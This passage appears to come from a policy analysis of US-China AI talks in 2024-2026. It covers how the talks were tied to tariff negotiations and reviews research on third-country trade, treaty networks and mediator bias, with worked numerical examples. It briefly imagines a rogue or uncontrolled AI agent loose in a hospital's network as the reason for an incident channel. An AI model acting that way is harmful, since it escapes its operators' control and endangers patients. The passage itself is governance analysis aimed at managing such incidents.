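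China risked very little trade by doing this. Washington was not going to block Chinese imports over a cancelled meeting on nuclear weapons, so exporters in both countries had no reason to object. The cost argument explains why a government would avoid breaking off trade, but not why it would avoid breaking off talks. Trade can protect a dialogue only if somebody links the two.

US and Chinese economic officials kept meeting after anger over Taiwan stopped the nuclear consultations, presumably because Beijing saw a benefit to itself in talks about finance and growth. Working groups that the US Treasury and its Chinese counterparts had set up in 2023 met in August and September 2024, in Shanghai and Beijing. Presidents could also still discuss nuclear weapons despite the suspension, and in November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use them.

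The volume of trade does not explain the reopening of AI talks in 2026 either. American goods trade with China fell by more than a quarter in 2025, when tariffs at one point reached 145 percent, yet the presidents agreed to AI talks the following May. Expectations of future trade fit better, because they had improved after a truce in October 2025, although the two presidents may simply have wanted both the truce and the talks.

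### How AI entered the trade negotiations in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to the truce at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, after trade officials had prepared it in Kuala Lumpur. The United States eased some tariffs and China paused some of its export controls, with the main terms to last until 10 November 2026. The two governments therefore needed to keep meeting to check on each other's promises and decide what would follow.

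By May 2026 the two countries had made their trade relationship more permanent. The presidents' summit in Beijing led to a Board of Trade, a joint body that would choose goods for tariff cuts, and to an agreement to hold AI talks. In late July officials still had no date for the AI talks, but the trade negotiations led by Bessent and He Lifeng already had a calendar of meetings.

In July the US Trade Representative announced duties of 12.5 percent on China over forced labour in supply chains, but the eighth round of trade talks still went ahead in New York in September and included the two countries' first exchange on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

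Three days later Bessent and He Lifeng held an unscheduled meeting in Washington, and Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. He said some Chinese deliveries under the truce "have not been perfect" and that he wanted to see whether they would improve, according to Yeni Şafak's *US and China extend trade truce to January 10*. He also said China was on course to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but was falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese leadership also discussed how to formalise the AI dialogue, with a channel for serious incidents and another meeting during the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November.

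That plan makes it a little more likely that the Shenzhen summit was meant to be the promised November exchange. Even if the governments intended separate talks, AI officials were relying on meetings arranged for trade negotiators and presidents.

Mint reported that the results of the September summit included the AI dialogue alongside the trade council, the truce extension and the $30 billion tariff arrangement. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) also lists a working group on agriculture and cooperation on finance and flights.

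The tariff framework was incomplete, as the two sides had agreed only to discuss cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. In his November speech, Bessent said the Board of Trade still had to determine those cuts, and he limited them to "non-sensitive goods", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still called the tariff deal unfinished. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

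At Shenzhen both sides promised more cooperation on AI and drug controls, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rules, but the promise of AI talks had now survived disputes over both tariffs and technology.

The tariff announcement of 25 November is a harder test. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that China understood it would face some tariffs and that the new rate was "within that understanding", with exemptions on about $30 billion of goods, according to The New Indian Express' *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs*. His claim has some support. Bloomberg Economics estimated that the proposal would bring the average effective rate on Chinese goods to about 31 percent, close to its level before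 the US Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's earlier tariffs in February. The claim is less convincing for the threatened 40 percent rate. An American official said that rate could apply if Beijing did not comply with the 2025 deal, but Washington has not said exactly what would trigger it.

Beijing responded on 26 November that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures" and asked for a return to consultation. Chinese experts quoted in *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries’ leaders* (Ma, 2026) saw the tariffs as an attempt to rebuild American leverage after the court ruling and the Republican losses in the midterm elections, but doubted the tariffs would have much effect.

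Tariff relief and a Chinese pause on new rare-earth controls both run out on 10 January 2027, and the suspended minerals ban would return after 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Copeland's theory suggests that the two governments will behave more nervously as these dates approach, even if trade continues. Repeated two-month extensions keep officials talking but give neither government much confidence about the following year.

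### What linkage gives and what it risks

Adding AI to trade talks can allow agreements that would fail if the two issues were negotiated separately. Suppose an American tariff cut would benefit Beijing by 3 points and hurt Washington by 1, while Chinese reports on AI incidents would benefit Washington by 3 and hurt Beijing by 1. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but if they exchange concessions, each gains 2 points overall. This works only if each side values what it receives more than what it gives up.

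There is no public evidence that the two governments made such an exchange in 2026. Bessent's complaints about China's performance concerned trade commitments, and he is not known to have offered lower tariffs in return for progress on AI. An incident channel may not require such an exchange, since both governments gain from avoiding a misunderstanding about a rogue AI agent.

The more certain benefit of trade talks is a standing channel for discussing AI. He Lifeng and Bessent can raise it whenever they meet about soybeans or tariffs, without negotiating over who should attend. The economic talks also have influential supporters in both countries, whereas few people would lose money if a separate AI dialogue stopped. Beijing's conduct in 2024 suggests that a quarrel over Taiwan may be less likely to disrupt economic talks than talks run by diplomats or arms control officials.

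AI talks that depend on trade talks could end for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose AI talks had an 80 percent chance of lasting a year by themselves, and trade talks had a 70 percent chance. If the risks were independent and AI talks could not continue without trade talks, the chance of AI talks lasting the year would fall to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, though, and may be too high, since the separate AI dialogue of 2024 and the nuclear consultations of 2023 each lasted one round.

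Trade talks have also resumed quickly after disputes. Tariffs peaked in April 2025, and negotiators met in Geneva the next month to lower them. In October, after a new dispute over export controls and a threat of higher tariffs, they met in Kuala Lumpur and reached a truce within days. Both sides came back because they were losing money. An AI dialogue attached to these talks might be interrupted more often than a separate one, but for less time.

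A trade dispute could cause AI talks to collapse in two ways, which would call for different remedies. If Beijing cancelled a round of trade talks over a 40 percent tariff, the AI discussion would be cancelled too because the same officials were due to attend. The governments could guard against this by naming deputies who meet only on AI. If Beijing instead withheld AI talks to get the tariff removed, deputies would not help, because their leaders would have told them not to attend.

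Congress is another risk. American legislators imposed the emigration condition of 1974, which wrecked a trade agreement that both governments wanted. Business Standard describes the present Congress as more hawkish than the administration and eager for tougher export controls. If Congress forced new measures on the White House, Beijing might retaliate against the trade channel even though Bessent had opposed them.

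The case for sharing a forum with trade talks is weakest for the incident channel. Trade negotiators can postpone a discussion of testing methods until tensions ease, but a warning about an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital's network may have to arrive within the hour, even during a tariff dispute. The people who send and receive such warnings would need standing orders to stay on duty when the trade talks stop. Neither government has said whether it will issue those orders.

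## Trade and treaty ties to third countries: what the statistics show

American trade with China did not rise and fall with the AI talks, but both countries also trade with almost every other state, and many of those states would lose money if the two fell out. Political scientists have studied whether such indirect ties help rivals manage their disputes by looking at whether an outsider mediates, whether one state starts a military dispute with the other, and whether the two sign an agreement. Of these outcomes, mediation is the closest to getting rivals to talk, and a signed agreement is the closest to setting up a dialogue or an incident channel. Military disputes are less relevant, because two states can avoid them without talking.

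### Which conflicts get a mediator

Böhmelt (2009), in *International Mediation and Social Networks*, studied conflicts from 1946 to 1995 and found that indirect ties between opponents predicted mediation better than direct ties did. Direct ties did not notably raise the chance of mediation, although states with many of them might be expected to accept a mediator more readily because they have more to save. He argues that direct ties lose their importance or break when a conflict begins. Indirect ties carry information between the opponents and possible mediators, and they can give outsiders a vital interest in stepping in.

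In a book chapter, Böhmelt (2011) gives the example of Egypt and Israel. The two had hardly any diplomatic contact or trade in the 1970s, but outsiders tried many times to mediate their disputes over the Sinai Peninsula. The United States, which had links with both, eventually brokered the Camp David agreements of 1978.

Trade with third countries seems to have the opposite effect from indirect ties in general. Böhmelt (2010), in *The Impact of Trade on International Mediation*, found that trade between opponents made mediation more likely, while their trade with outsiders made it less likely. He argued that opponents that trade heavily with each other have a strong reason to accept mediation, because finding other markets is expensive and each is vulnerable to the other's sanctions. A state that can sell its goods elsewhere loses less by letting a dispute drag on. An indirect tie may therefore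 help if it gives an outsider a reason to step in, but hinder if it lets the opponents do without each other.

Mediation also needs a willing outsider. *Regional Influences on Mediation Behavior*, a study of military disputes from 1946 to 2000, found that the stronger states in a region and states that belonged to the same institutions as the opponents were more likely to mediate.

The opponents must also believe what the mediator tells them. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on a formal model by Andrew Kydd in which bias can make a mediator more credible. If a government friendly to Washington warns that Beijing will not back down, Washington has reason to listen, because a friend that expected Beijing to yield would have encouraged Washington to hold out for more. Beijing would have less reason to believe the same government's warnings about American resolve. Crescenzi and colleagues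 add that democratic mediators have more to lose by lying, since their own press may expose them.

These findings all concern states already in conflict. The United States and China were at peace when they opened their AI talks, and their presidents and trade officials could speak to each other directly, so they hardly needed a mediator. Böhmelt's finding on indirect ties would matter more if a crisis led the two governments to cut those contacts.

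### How a third country could restrain two rivals

Kinne (2014), in *Does third-party trade reduce conflict?*, asks whether a third country's trade with two rivals makes either of them less likely to start a military dispute. The third country's trade with the likely target gives it a reason to oppose a conflict, because crises also hurt bystanders. For example, after North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, tourism to South Korea fell, and Sony and Honda temporarily stopped moving staff to the Korean peninsula. The third country's trade with the likely aggressor lets it show its opposition by threatening sanctions.

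An outsider's threat of sanctions can be a costly signal, like those that Gartzke, Li and Boehmer described rivals sending. A government that depends on the aggressor's market will rarely threaten sanctions, so the aggressor learns something when it does. The aggressor will ignore threats from a government with no trade to lose, because that government can make them as often as it likes. Kinne's examples of outsiders that punished a belligerent include American sanctions against India in 1971, over its war with Pakistan, and against Turkey in 1974, over its invasion of Cyprus.

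A simpler argument is that the aggressor holds back for fear of losing its own trade with third countries. Economists call such a loss an opportunity cost. Kinne expected its effect to be uncertain, because a state with many trading partners has more to lose but can also replace a lost partner more easily, which may make it bolder.

The signalling argument needs the third country to depend on the aggressor, while the opportunity-cost argument needs the aggressor to depend on the third country. Kinne can separate them because he measures dependence in one direction at a time. The dependence of country a on country b is:

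w(a,b) = √[(a's imports from b + a's exports to b) ÷ a's GDP]

The square root reduces the influence of extreme values. Kinne then takes a possible initiator i, a possible target j and each third country k, and multiplies k's dependence on i by its dependence on j. The product is zero if k does not trade with both. He combines these products into one score for the pair:

signalling ties = [Σ w(k,i) × w(k,j)]^(1−α) × N^α ÷ (n − 2)

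Here Σ sums the products over all third countries, N is the number of third countries that trade with both i and j, and n is the number of states in the world that year. α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much the number of third countries counts relative to the strength of their ties. Kinne sets it at 0.5, which balances the two, and says his results hold if he raises or lowers it by 0.3.

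Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has only five states: an initiator, a target and three third countries.

| Third country (k) | GDP | Trade with initiator | Trade with target | w(k,i) | w(k,j) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $100 billion | $64 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B | $10,000 billion | $400 billion | $900 billion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| C | $1,000 billion | $360 billion | None | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

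The products add up to 0.26, and two countries trade with both rivals. With α at 0.5, the score is √0.26 × √2 ÷ 3, or about 0.24. Country B's economy is 25 times larger than A's, but A contributes more than three times as much because it would suffer more from losing either market. Country C depends heavily on the initiator but contributes nothing, because it has no trade with the target.

If C began to trade even $10 billion a year with the target, its product would rise to 0.06 and the pair's score to about 0.33. Adding the same amount to A's trade with the target would raise the score only to about 0.25. A new third country raises the score more because it is one more government that could send a signal.

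For opportunity costs, Kinne replaces w(k,i) with w(i,k), the initiator's dependence on the third country. If the initiator's GDP is $10,000 billion, its dependence on A is only 0.1, and A's product falls from 0.20 to 0.04. B's product stays at 0.06 because B's economy is the same size as the initiator's. The opportunity-cost score is about 0.15. A could therefore send a costly signal, but the initiator would lose little if A stopped trading with it.

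### What Kinne found

Kinne applied these measures to 943,152 observations from 1950 to 2001. Each observation records whether one state started a militarised dispute with another in a given year, so a dispute started by China against the United States would be counted separately from one started by the United States against China. He controlled for trade between the two states, military capabilities, alliances, distance, democracy and how long the two had been at peace.

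When he tested the two measures separately, both seemed to discourage disputes. Moving from the lowest to the highest value of signalling ties cut the predicted chance of starting a dispute by more than 85 percent, and the same move for opportunity costs cut it by about 70 percent. But the measures have a correlation of about 0.8, so the apparent effect of either could have been due to the other. When he put both in one model, signalling ties still cut the predicted chance by nearly 80 percent, while opportunity costs had almost no effect.

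The percentage fall is large, but the predicted chance was already small, at no more than a few in 10,000 a year for an average pair. An 80 percent fall from 3 in 10,000, for example, would leave 0.6 in 10,000. Few real pairs, if any, move from one end of the scale to the other, so a realistic change in trade would have a much smaller effect. The result in the combined model only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. It was stronger when Kinne compared each pair with itself over time and found that pairs became less likely to start disputes as they built up more signalling ties.

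The effect was close to zero where the third countries had many trading partners or were very open to trade, and clear where they had few other markets. This fits the argument, because a country that can easily replace a lost market gives up little by threatening to leave it. Ties sharply reduced disputes when the third countries were militarily strong, but had no effect when they were weak. It also made a difference whether the third countries had many diplomatic missions, but membership of many international organisations mattered little.

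Kinne lists South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Ireland and Japan among the key third countries for the United States and China in the 1990s, and several of them are now part of the chip supply chain. The list fits badly with his other results. Singapore, Malaysia and Ireland are among the most open trading economies and none is a major military power, so ties through them are the kind that he found had little or no effect. Japan and South Korea have stronger armed forces, but both are American allies, and Beijing might see a threat from either as part of American policy.

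Governments often make threats in private, and a threat that works leaves no sanctions to count. Kinne therefore looked for traces of failed threats instead of observing signals directly. If outsiders use trade to punish aggressors, their trade ties should weaken after a dispute begins and their sanctions should increase. He found both, with the clearest rise in sanctions a year after the dispute. This supports his explanation, although trade could also weaken because the dispute frightens companies.

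### Weaker and opposite findings on conflict

Other researchers have found that trade with third countries restrains rivals only under certain conditions, or even makes disputes more likely. Li and Yang (2025) summarise several of these studies in *Extended Trade Dependence, Alliance Network Centrality, and Conflict Initiation*. Timothy Peterson found in 2011 that trade with third countries made disputes less likely between politically similar states and more likely between dissimilar ones. He reasoned that the gains from trade also affect security, so a government may worry about a rival that grows stronger through trade with others. The United States and China are politically dissimilar by most standards, so if Peterson is right, their growing trade with third countries could make disputes between them more likely.

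Kleinberg, Robinson and French found in 2012 that two states were less likely to have a dispute when each had few other trading partners, and so few alternatives to trading with each other. As in Böhmelt's result on mediation, a wide choice of other markets removes a reason for restraint. The United States and China both have such a choice for most goods, though chips and minerals are exceptions.

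Naval strength can also affect how much trade with third countries restrains a state from starting a conflict, since about 80 percent of world trade goes by sea. In *Naval Power and Effects of Third-Party Trade on Conflict* (2021), Feldman, Eiran and Rubin found that this trade restrained an initiator less if the initiator had a strong navy, because it could more easily switch to other partners during a conflict. The trade restrained an initiator more if the target had a strong navy, because the target could do more damage to the initiator's trade. The United States and China both have large navies, so the two effects work in opposite directions and the net result is unclear.

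Li and Yang examine a potential aggressor's trade with the target's military allies, using more than 1.4 million observations from 1951 to 2012. The allies could punish the aggressor by cutting trade, but each would rather keep trading and leave the others to bear the cost. The aggressor may also find new customers in the meantime. According to research they cite, hostile third countries cut trade with a state at war by only about 30 percent on average, even in a full-scale war.

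Li and Yang found that after 1950 this trade deterred disputes only when the target had a powerful and well-connected ally that could press the others to join in. Between 1870 and 1950, it deterred disputes even when the target had no such ally. They think the change came about because alliances were less reliable after 1950.

This kind of restraint would affect Beijing more than Washington. The United States has many allies, and China trades heavily with them. Li and Yang count only one formal defensive ally for China since the Second World War, North Korea, whose trade with the United States is negligible. An American president therefore has little reason to fear economic punishment by China's allies.

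These studies contradict Kinne less than they seem to. They mostly measure how much the rivals trade with outsiders, and Kinne also found no reliable effect from the rivals' own dependence on outsiders. His positive result concerns how much outsiders depend on the rivals. Peterson's finding is harder to reconcile with that result, because a third country could trade heavily with two dissimilar rivals and so score highly on both measures.

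### Shared treaty partners

Two governments that would both gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one because they don't trust each other to comply or can't agree on terms. Kinne (2013) argues in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation* that agreements with the same third countries help with both problems. If Norway has signed a treaty with Moscow, for example, Washington learns that a government it knows well was willing to take the risk, and can see what terms Moscow accepted.

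His example of rivals is the American–Soviet agreement on cultural and scientific exchanges. The two governments discussed exchanges at a 1955 summit in Geneva but failed to agree. American officials feared spies and propaganda, and Soviet officials feared American media. Moscow also preferred a text with only general principles, while Washington wanted explicit assurances that exchanges would be equal and reciprocal. The Soviet Union then signed exchange agreements with four American allies: Belgium and Norway in 1956, and France and Britain in 1957. Washington and Moscow signed their own in 1958. The United States later signed agreements with Romania, Poland and Yugoslavia.

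Agreements with a third country can also make it damaging for the other two to have no agreement with each other. A fisheries agreement between Japan and South Korea took effect in January 1999, and one between China and Japan followed in June 2000. China had asked for access to Japanese waters for 4,000 vessels, but Japan allowed only 600. Chinese crews moved into South Korean waters instead and soon caught more fish there than the South Koreans did. South Korea demanded faster talks, and its agreement with China took effect in June 2001.

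To see whether such cases are typical, Kinne collected 1,709 agreements between pairs of states from the Second World War to 1980: 413 on trade in commodities, 475 on military matters other than alliances, 486 on science and technology, and 335 on fisheries. He used a computer simulation in which each state proposes an agreement to the partner that suits it best, and the partner accepts only if it also gains. He then adjusted the weight given to each influence, such as trade or shared partners, until the simulated treaties resembled the real ones as closely as possible.

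One additional shared treaty partner made a new agreement between two states about 73 percent more likely. The increase was 75 percent for agreements on commodities, 76 percent for military matters, 121 percent for science, and nearly 300 percent for fisheries. Each agreement a possible partner had with a country that had no treaty with the first state added only about 5 percent. Shared partners therefore seem to matter more than a state's general readiness to sign treaties.

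The 73 percent increase compares two possible agreements that differ only by one shared partner. If the chance of an agreement was 1 percent, an extra shared partner would raise it to about 1.7 percent, and most such pairs would still sign nothing. The effect multiplies with each added partner. Kinne notes that five shared partners make an agreement about 15 times as likely, but by the same arithmetic ten would make it more than 240 times as likely. The formula therefore cannot give a literal forecast for large states that share dozens of partners.

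He used the model to predict American agreements with the Soviet bloc after 1980. When the model included only the usual influences, such as distance, trade and military power, it underestimated the chance of agreements with smaller countries such as Hungary and Czechoslovakia. When he added shared partners and the number of agreements each state had, the predicted chance was at least 70 percent for every country in the group. East–West relations improved during the 1980s, but he did not have enough data on later treaties to check the predictions properly.

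Agreements on one subject can also affect agreements on another. Kinne and Peinhardt (2024), in *Bilateral treaty networks*, studied investment treaties and defence cooperation agreements from 1990 to 2010. An investment treaty protects foreign companies and lets them take disputes with a government to international arbitration. A defence cooperation agreement covers routine military work such as joint exercises, research and arms sales. Two states with an investment treaty were about 95 percent more likely to sign a defence agreement, but two states with a defence agreement were about 21 percent less likely to sign an investment treaty.

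Kinne and Peinhardt attribute the difference to what governments want from each kind of treaty. Rich countries that invest abroad prefer weaker partners that will accept their terms, while governments that sign defence agreements look for like-minded groups. A country with about 38 defence agreements (roughly Argentina's number) was about 75 percent less likely to be chosen for an investment treaty than one with eight (roughly Ecuador's number).

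States that had investment treaties with the same third countries were also more likely to sign a defence agreement with each other. Indonesia and the Philippines had investment treaties with six of the same countries in 1995 and signed a defence agreement in 1997. Having defence agreements with the same third countries had no effect on whether two states signed an investment treaty.

This order, with economic agreements first and security agreements later, loosely resembles what happened in 2026, when AI entered the American–Chinese trade talks. But the United States and China negotiated over an investment treaty for years without concluding one, and a temporary tariff truce is a much weaker commitment than a treaty. Defence cooperation agreements also usually join friendly governments, while an incident channel is for governments that distrust each other.

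Shared partners may also help an agreement work after governments have signed it. In *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, Kinne found that defence agreements led to more cooperation in practice when the two states had extensive ties to the same third countries. He argues that such ties bring the two states' policies closer together, which makes joint work easier and more useful. Of the statistical findings, this one is the most relevant to what keeps a dialogue going, but it too concerns states that have already chosen to cooperate on defence.

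### Selection, reverse causation and AI talks

The data leave out many of the cases that matter most, because treaty collections list the agreements governments signed and not the offers rivals turned down. Mediators also tend to enter the hardest conflicts, so it is hard to tell whether a mediator came because of a tie to a third country or because the conflict was too serious for the opponents to settle alone.

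The direction of cause is also uncertain. Kinne found that disputes reduce third-country trade ties, which may explain some of the link between weak ties and frequent disputes. The expectation of trouble may also reduce these ties, as with trade between rivals. The ties would then look protective when they only reflected calm. He compared each pair of states with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as geography but not the effect of a change in leaders or in their expectations.

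A common cause could explain the American–Soviet exchange agreement as well. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev sought better relations with many Western countries. He might have reached an agreement with Washington in 1958 even if Belgium and Norway had signed nothing, since the same change of policy led to all these agreements. The smaller countries may have signed first because they were easier to deal with.

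Montgomery (2025) argues more broadly in *Relationally Challenged* that network researchers in international relations often infer ties from shared characteristics or memberships when they should use direct ties, and invent new measures without reference to existing theories or tools. The first criticism hardly applies to Kinne, who uses recorded trade and signed treaties. The second partly applies to his trade score, because theory does not determine how much weight to give the number of third countries compared with their dependence, although his results hold for a wide range of weights.

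Even if the effects are real, ties to third countries are unlikely to explain why the American–Chinese AI talks began in 2024, lapsed and resumed in 2026. Almost every country traded with both throughout, so N in Kinne's formula was already close to its maximum. The formula's other main part, how heavily third countries depend on the two rivals, usually changes only gradually. Gradual change could make talks somewhat more likely over decades, but it cannot easily explain a stop and a restart within two and a half years.

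The signalling argument also depends on a third country putting its own trade at risk over AI talks, and there is no public sign that any government has threatened this. Governments threaten sanctions over invasions because a war, unlike a failure to hold talks, has victims and a date. The argument would apply better if an AI accident led one rival to prepare a military response, since third countries would then face the losses that Kinne describes.

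Agreements on AI can change faster than trade. A better test would take many pairs of rivals, list every AI agreement each rival had signed with a third country and its date, and check whether the two had partners in common before direct talks began. China's AI partnerships with 28 nations came too late to help open the 2026 dialogue, but they could still affect what it produces. If Washington and Beijing each agreed with the same third country on what counts as an AI incident, their officials could compare the two definitions before trying to write a joint one.

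## Third countries and unofficial meetings as hosts and go-betweens

No public account names a third country as a mediator in opening the American–Chinese AI talks in either 2024 or 2026. Governments can keep a go-between secret for years, so one may still come to light, but the known steps make that unlikely. After Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, arranged the Geneva meeting during a January visit to Bangkok, according to The Swiss Times' *China & USA Meet In Geneva* (2024). In 2026 the presidents agreed in Beijing to hold talks, and their trade officials held the first round in New York, so no third country hosted either meeting.

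The two governments also had plenty of ways to reach each other. Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng on 6 November 2026, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, five days later in a call China had requested, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

### From lending a room to pressing a rival

A third party can provide a venue, bring many states together, carry messages, propose text or press a government to talk. A host only has to be acceptable to both sides, but a state that proposes text must know roughly what each side will sign, and one that applies pressure needs something to offer or withhold. Very few states have such leverage over Washington or Beijing.

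Switzerland hosted the US-China talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. An Associated Press report in The Independent said it was not immediately clear why the two governments had chosen the city. *Switzerland's good offices* (2025), published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, lists hosting as one of three kinds of "good offices", the Swiss government's term for helping others to talk. It describes Switzerland as both host and co-mediator of a 2002 ceasefire in Sudan's Nuba Mountains, but only as host of the Iran nuclear negotiations between 2008 and 2015. The AI talks look like the Iranian case, since there was little to mediate. An American official said beforehand that the aim was to communicate about each side's approach and not to cooperate, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI*.

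A venue in a third country can be useful when neither leader wants to be seen visiting the other. Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, recalls that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in 1985, before they trusted each other, and settled few of their disputes there. Trump and Xi did not have this problem in 2026, since each visited the other's capital.

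Switzerland may have had more influence over trade. The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce, Then Copy Its Playbook* (2025) credits Swiss shuttle diplomacy with bringing China and the United States together in Geneva in May 2025, when they agreed to a 90-day tariff truce. If that is right, Swiss diplomats helped revive the trade negotiations to which AI was added 16 months later. But the presidents had to make a new truce in autumn 2025, so the Swiss contribution to the AI talks would be remote. An analyst quoted in Swissinfo's *China–US tariff talks place Swiss diplomacy on centre stage* thought Switzerland could offer the two powers a platform but had little capacity to mediate between them.

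The clearest example of pressure came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Before the United States and China reached their September agreement, he called on them to discuss the future of AI, as Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reported. He could embarrass the two governments, but he had nothing to withhold from them.

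### Should a mediator be neutral?

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a government will more readily believe bad news about its opponent from a mediator that favours its own side, although diplomats often say that a mediator must be impartial. A simple case illustrates Kydd's reasoning. Its costs come from an example in Fey and Ramsay's *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), and its other numbers are invented.

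Governments A and B are dividing something worth 100 points. A fight would on average give A 40 points and B 60, before subtracting each side's losses from the fighting. Those losses would be 10 points for A, and for B either 10 if it is tough or 50 if it is weak. Only B knows which it is. B will therefore accept no less than 50 points if it is tough, but as little as 10 if it is weak.

A can safely keep 50 points. If it asks for 90, a weak B agrees, but a tough B fights and A ends up with 30. If both types are equally likely, asking for 90 gives A an average of 60, more than the safe 50, so A asks for 90 and there is a fight half the time.

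If A believes a mediator whose information about B is right three times in four, A asks for 90 only when it hears that B is weak, and the chance of a fight drops from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. But a neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a fight will always say that B is tough, because A then asks for less. A knows this, so it ignores the warning.

Suppose instead that the mediator gains m for every point A receives and loses C if there is a fight. When the mediator thinks B is weak, it will say so if:

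m × (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 40) − 0.25 × C ≥ m × 50

This requires m to be at least C ÷ 110. When it thinks B is tough, it will say so if:

m × 50 ≥ m × (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 40) − 0.75 × C

This requires m to be at most 0.3 × C. A mediator who cares too little about A's share exaggerates B's toughness to keep the peace, and one who cares too much encourages A to gamble. An earlier version of the article, Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2002), uses a more general model and also concludes that the mediator must be somewhat biased, but not too much.

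Kydd's two main cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the islands. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain and the rulers did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian officials warned Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, to take a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia sympathised with Serbia, and Milošević gave in. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion was unimportant. Bias may also do harm, because if A was already going to ask for only 50, a believable report that B is weak would make A ask for more.

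Fey and Ramsay object that the model assumes the mediator has information without explaining how it got it. A mediator that learns about B only by talking to B learns nothing useful, because a weak B has the same reason to pretend to be tough with the mediator as with A. They prove that passing on information can change the outcome only if the mediator has a source of its own. Their example is Robert Gates, the American envoy who used US intelligence and war games in 1990 to show India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war. When they reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states, passing on information without such a source had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

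Beber (2012) disputes the claim that bias helps, arguing in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the mediators most likely to settle a dispute are unlikely to step in. If so, the data would understate how effective mediation can be. By contrast, Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, found that mediators close to the government in civil wars were particularly good at producing settlements, because their presence eased the government's fear that rebels would exploit a deal. That reasoning does not easily apply to two great powers, neither of which depends on the other for recognition.

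Svensson still thinks neutral states can help start talks and bring in a more powerful mediator. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which helped turn Washington from Israel's supporter into a peace broker.

All this work concerns violent conflict, where the uncertainty is usually over who will fight. American and Chinese officials who discuss AI need to know whether the other side will keep its word, and Kydd's own answer to that question is different. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a mediator cannot build trust in a single encounter if it is biased towards one side or only wants cooperation. It has to care about the issue and hold a moderate position. Wanting to protect a reputation for honesty can make up for some bias or indifference, which favours states that expect to mediate again.

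If the two governments ever needed a mediator on AI, Fey and Ramsay's condition that a mediator have its own source of information might be the hardest to meet. Britain is a possible candidate because its AI Security Institute has tested unreleased American models and can download open Chinese ones, so it would know something about both countries' systems that neither government had told it. But Beijing might well reject a close American ally.

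### Britain, Singapore and the UN as conveners

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its officials chose the guests and negotiated the declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections within his own party. On the first day Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. China was not among the governments that agreed the next day to work together on testing new models.

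Britain's Bletchley summit may have made it easier for Biden and Xi to agree to AI talks two weeks later, but it is hard to show that they would not have agreed anyway. Both governments endorsed the same description of the danger at Bletchley. But Wang Yi had already visited Washington in late October to prepare the presidents' meeting, and both countries had supported a call to action at an earlier summit on military AI in The Hague. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) includes that effort among its evidence of common ground.

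Singapore has brought together officials and scientists. RSIS, itself a Singaporean institution, calls the country a trusted interlocutor. In February 2024 Singapore co-hosted a consultation for Asian governments on military AI, and it has signed an American declaration on the subject. In April 2025, at the height of the tariff dispute, it hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a conference on AI safety research. They included people from American AI companies, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities on how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release.

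The consensus probably did not cause the talks, since it bound no government and the presidents did not agree to them until a year later. RSIS had warned in 2024 that a new Trump administration might suspend the bilateral talks and that other platforms would then matter more. The Singapore conference was one such platform, and it kept researchers from both countries working on a common text while their governments had no AI dialogue.

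The large meetings of summer 2026 came after the May agreement, so at most they influenced the September talks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes who took part in the meetings and what resulted.

| Meeting | American and Chinese roles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, 15–17 June | United States a member; China not a member | Nine declarations, including one on children's safety online; discussion of sharing information on incidents |
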